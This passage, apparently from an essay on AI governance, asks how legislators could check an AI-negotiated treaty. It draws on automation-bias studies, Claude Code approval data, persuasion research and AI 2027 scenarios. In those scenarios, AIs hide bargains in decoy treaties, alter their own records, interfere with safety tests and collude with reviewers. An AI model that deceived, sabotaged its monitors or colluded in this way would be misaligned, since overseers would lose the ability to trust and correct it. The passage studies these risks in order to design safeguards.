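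AI Futures Project suggests that leaders wrongly trust Consensus-1 because they think the treaty is much narrower than it is, are far less intelligent than the AIs tricking them, and have few alternatives besides war. Careful reading might correct their mistake about the treaty's scope, but it would not solve the other two problems.

These stories are thought experiments whose writers chose the outcomes, so they show how ratification could fail but not how likely that is. The 2026 variant also only weakly confirms the original, because its author borrowed Consensus-1 from *AI 2027* after trying other endings and admits that the resemblance may reflect a lack of imagination.

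### How closely people check an AI's work

Reviewers can miss errors even when nobody is trying to deceive them. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system and discount evidence that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this bias persists with new AI tools, although its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

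*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, which made the system seem credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent. A deceptive AI negotiator could win a legislature's trust in the same way, by producing excellent small treaties for a few years before a harmful large one.

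Other experiments found much less deference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found automation bias rates of 9.0 and 3.9 per cent in its two samples. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a rate of about 7 per cent among pathologists, who were reluctant to abandon their first judgement even when the AI was right. Legislators who behaved like this might reject good treaties more often than they accepted bad ones.

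A pathologist can check an AI's output by examining the tissue directly, but a merger of two superintelligent systems would be among the hardest things to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to check.

Programmers provide the closest thing to a large record of people ratifying an AI's decisions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has traditionally asked users for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in a test Anthropic arranged, 1,053 paid testers each received one request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 per cent refused. An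 automated AI check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

Adding the testers to the AI check would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, because they refused just six of the 116 commands it missed. However, Anthropic published these figures while promoting the automated check, and the testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects.

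A treaty vote is more like the decision Claude Code's users make when the agent presents a whole plan for approval, which they reject 39 per cent of the time. Some may just want a different plan, but people probably look harder at a few large decisions than at hundreds of small ones. This favours giving negotiators a mandate for routine agreements, because a legislature that had to approve a thousand fuel contracts a year might be too tired to read a merger agreement. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

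Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that this rose to more than 40 per cent by their 750th session. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic argues that people can oversee an agent without approving every action if they can intervene when it matters. State A could supervise supply contracts this way, but it could not interrupt a merger once its old systems were gone. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

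### When the AI argues for its own agreement

State A's legislators would probably ask their AI to explain the treaty, and it might be a more persuasive advocate than any human they had heard. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AIs with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. The humans included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policy questions and had three weeks to prepare, but the AIs still shifted opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than they did. Among people who initially opposed the position being argued, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

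The AIs' advantage seems to have come from how much information they supplied. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, while an AI limited to human speed and message length made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had trained against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

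When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, the AIs' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A pause between the AI's last briefing and the vote might therefore help, but these figures don't show how much of the effect would fade in thirty days. The participants were also online volunteers whose conversations with the AIs typically lasted 14 minutes. Legislators have advisers and political opponents to challenge what an AI tells them, but they might also talk to it every day.

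### Review by a separately built AI

State A could ask an AI from another developer to search the treaty and the design of the joint successor for hidden terms. This would help when human reviewers are tired or lack expertise. If two such AIs each missed 11 per cent of dangerous terms, and their errors were independent, both would miss only about 1.2 per cent. But if they missed the same terms, the second would add nothing, and a deceptive negotiator would look for terms that both miss. When the safety company Apollo Research designed attacks to get past Claude Code's automated check, the check missed 12 per cent of them, and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it.

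The negotiator might also sabotage its reviewers or collude with them, as Agent-4 does with Agent-5. In the slowdown ending, American diplomats warn China that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer tests that China can run in its own data centres. Older Chinese models run the tests and report no problems. But DeepCent-2 has in effect run security at those data centres, so it may have interfered with the tests. State A would have to run its checks on computers that its negotiator had never controlled.

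Humans must then decide which AI to believe. In the 2026 variant, the American government has Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other for a week. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is working against its makers. But Agent-4 has altered its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so human experts find the results ambiguous. The President shuts Agent-4 down anyway because it is more likely than not to be misaligned. State A's legislators could follow a similar rule and reject any merger on which independent reviewers disagreed. A dishonest reviewer could then block a good merger, but State A would keep what it already had.

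### Plain-language statements

The treaty could come with a short statement of what each side gives up. This would reduce the large number of claims that made the AIs in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments so persuasive. But *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that explanations can make people rely on an AI too much, and that they reduce this over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone.

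The statement should therefore contain testable facts. For the 60–40 merger, it could give the smallest share State A might end up with, the observations that would reduce its share to that level, and the date after which State A could no longer withdraw. *Trusting the Tool* also notes that people rely less on an AI if they decide before seeing its recommendation, so before the AI briefs them, the legislators could record the lowest share they would accept.

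A summary of an agreement's text cannot reveal a bargain that the text leaves out. China's leaders could have read an accurate account of every clause in the decoy treaty and learned nothing about the division of space. They would have had to examine the goals of Consensus-1 to discover it.

### Staged agreements

State A could transfer a tenth of its systems to the joint successor, watch what happened, and vote again before transferring more. This would catch faults that appear only in use, such as a weighting that shifts faster than expected. In the slowdown ending, chip replacement takes months, which leaves time for further votes. The last vote would have to come while most chips still ran the old AIs, because Consensus-1 could enforce the treaty by itself once it ran on a large majority. The interim terms would have to hold until then.

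Approving an agreement in stages offers little protection against a patient deceiver, because another vote helps only if new information can come to light before it. In the race ending of AI 2027, Consensus-1 waits until it is very sure of winning, and people trust it more with every week that passes without treachery. In the slowdown ending, China's leaders have months to change their minds, but they don't discover the real bargain in that time.

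### Time for outside experts

Outsiders are one source of new information. In the slowdown ending, the American company brings in several dozen independent researchers, who question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its earlier work. The copies cannot coordinate, so they contradict one another under detailed questioning. State A's experts could question copies of its negotiator about the talks in the same way, but they would need enough time. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure appeared to make automation bias more severe, though it did not make it more frequent.

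Outside experts reduce the legislature's dependence on insiders and on one AI's account, but only while they can follow the AI's work. By the time Safer-4 exists, human researchers cannot keep up, even with AIs tutoring them. Experts may also disagree, which lets officials choose the advice they prefer. When China wants a quick way to make its AI safe, hundreds of experts claim to have one, and its leaders choose a method that everyone in the room thinks is likely to work.

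### Whether a failed review justifies full authority

Suppose State A tries all these methods and its legislators still cannot tell whether their AI has deceived them. One could argue that State A should then keep the AI out of the talks, or restrict it to agreements that humans can understand and undo. Someone who favours speed might instead propose dropping the review. The objection is that an AI too untrustworthy for humans to review its agreements is also too untrustworthy for full authority, since with no review it could bind State A without even writing a convincing decoy.

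The objection is weaker if the legislators can't understand the agreement because it is too complex, rather than because the AI deceives them. An honest AI might negotiate a merger that no human could follow, and State A might trust it because of years of careful tests, much as passengers trust an autopilot they don't understand. But the legislators could also ask an honest AI which terms they would dislike if they understood them. Their reactions to those terms could correct the AI's mistakes about what State A wants, so a review would still be useful.

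A state that fears its rivals may feel it has to use an AI it doubts. Suppose an honest merger would be worth 100 to State A, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the AI has hidden something that would mean a loss of 1,000 for State A. With yearly doubling, a thirty-day review reduces the value of an honest merger to 94.5. Suppose also that the legislators never reject an honest merger, and that State A gets 0 if it rejects a merger.

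| Share of deceptions the review exposes | State A expects if it signs at once | State A expects if it reviews first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −10 | −15 |
| 5% | −10 | −10 |
| 15% | −10 | 0 |
| 50% | −10 | 35 |

The review is better than signing at once if it exposes more than about 5 per cent of deceptions, roughly the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused when they were most tired. Legislators might do worse, because a superintelligent AI would hide its deception, whereas the dangerous commands in the test were obvious. But if the review exposes less than 15 per cent, State A does better to refuse the merger than to sign it, with or without a review.

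That changes if State A would lose more than 10 by staying out, perhaps because its rivals would merge without it. Signing at once would be the least bad choice if its legislators also had almost no chance of exposing a deception. State A would be giving full authority to an AI it did not trust, because it was more afraid of being left behind.
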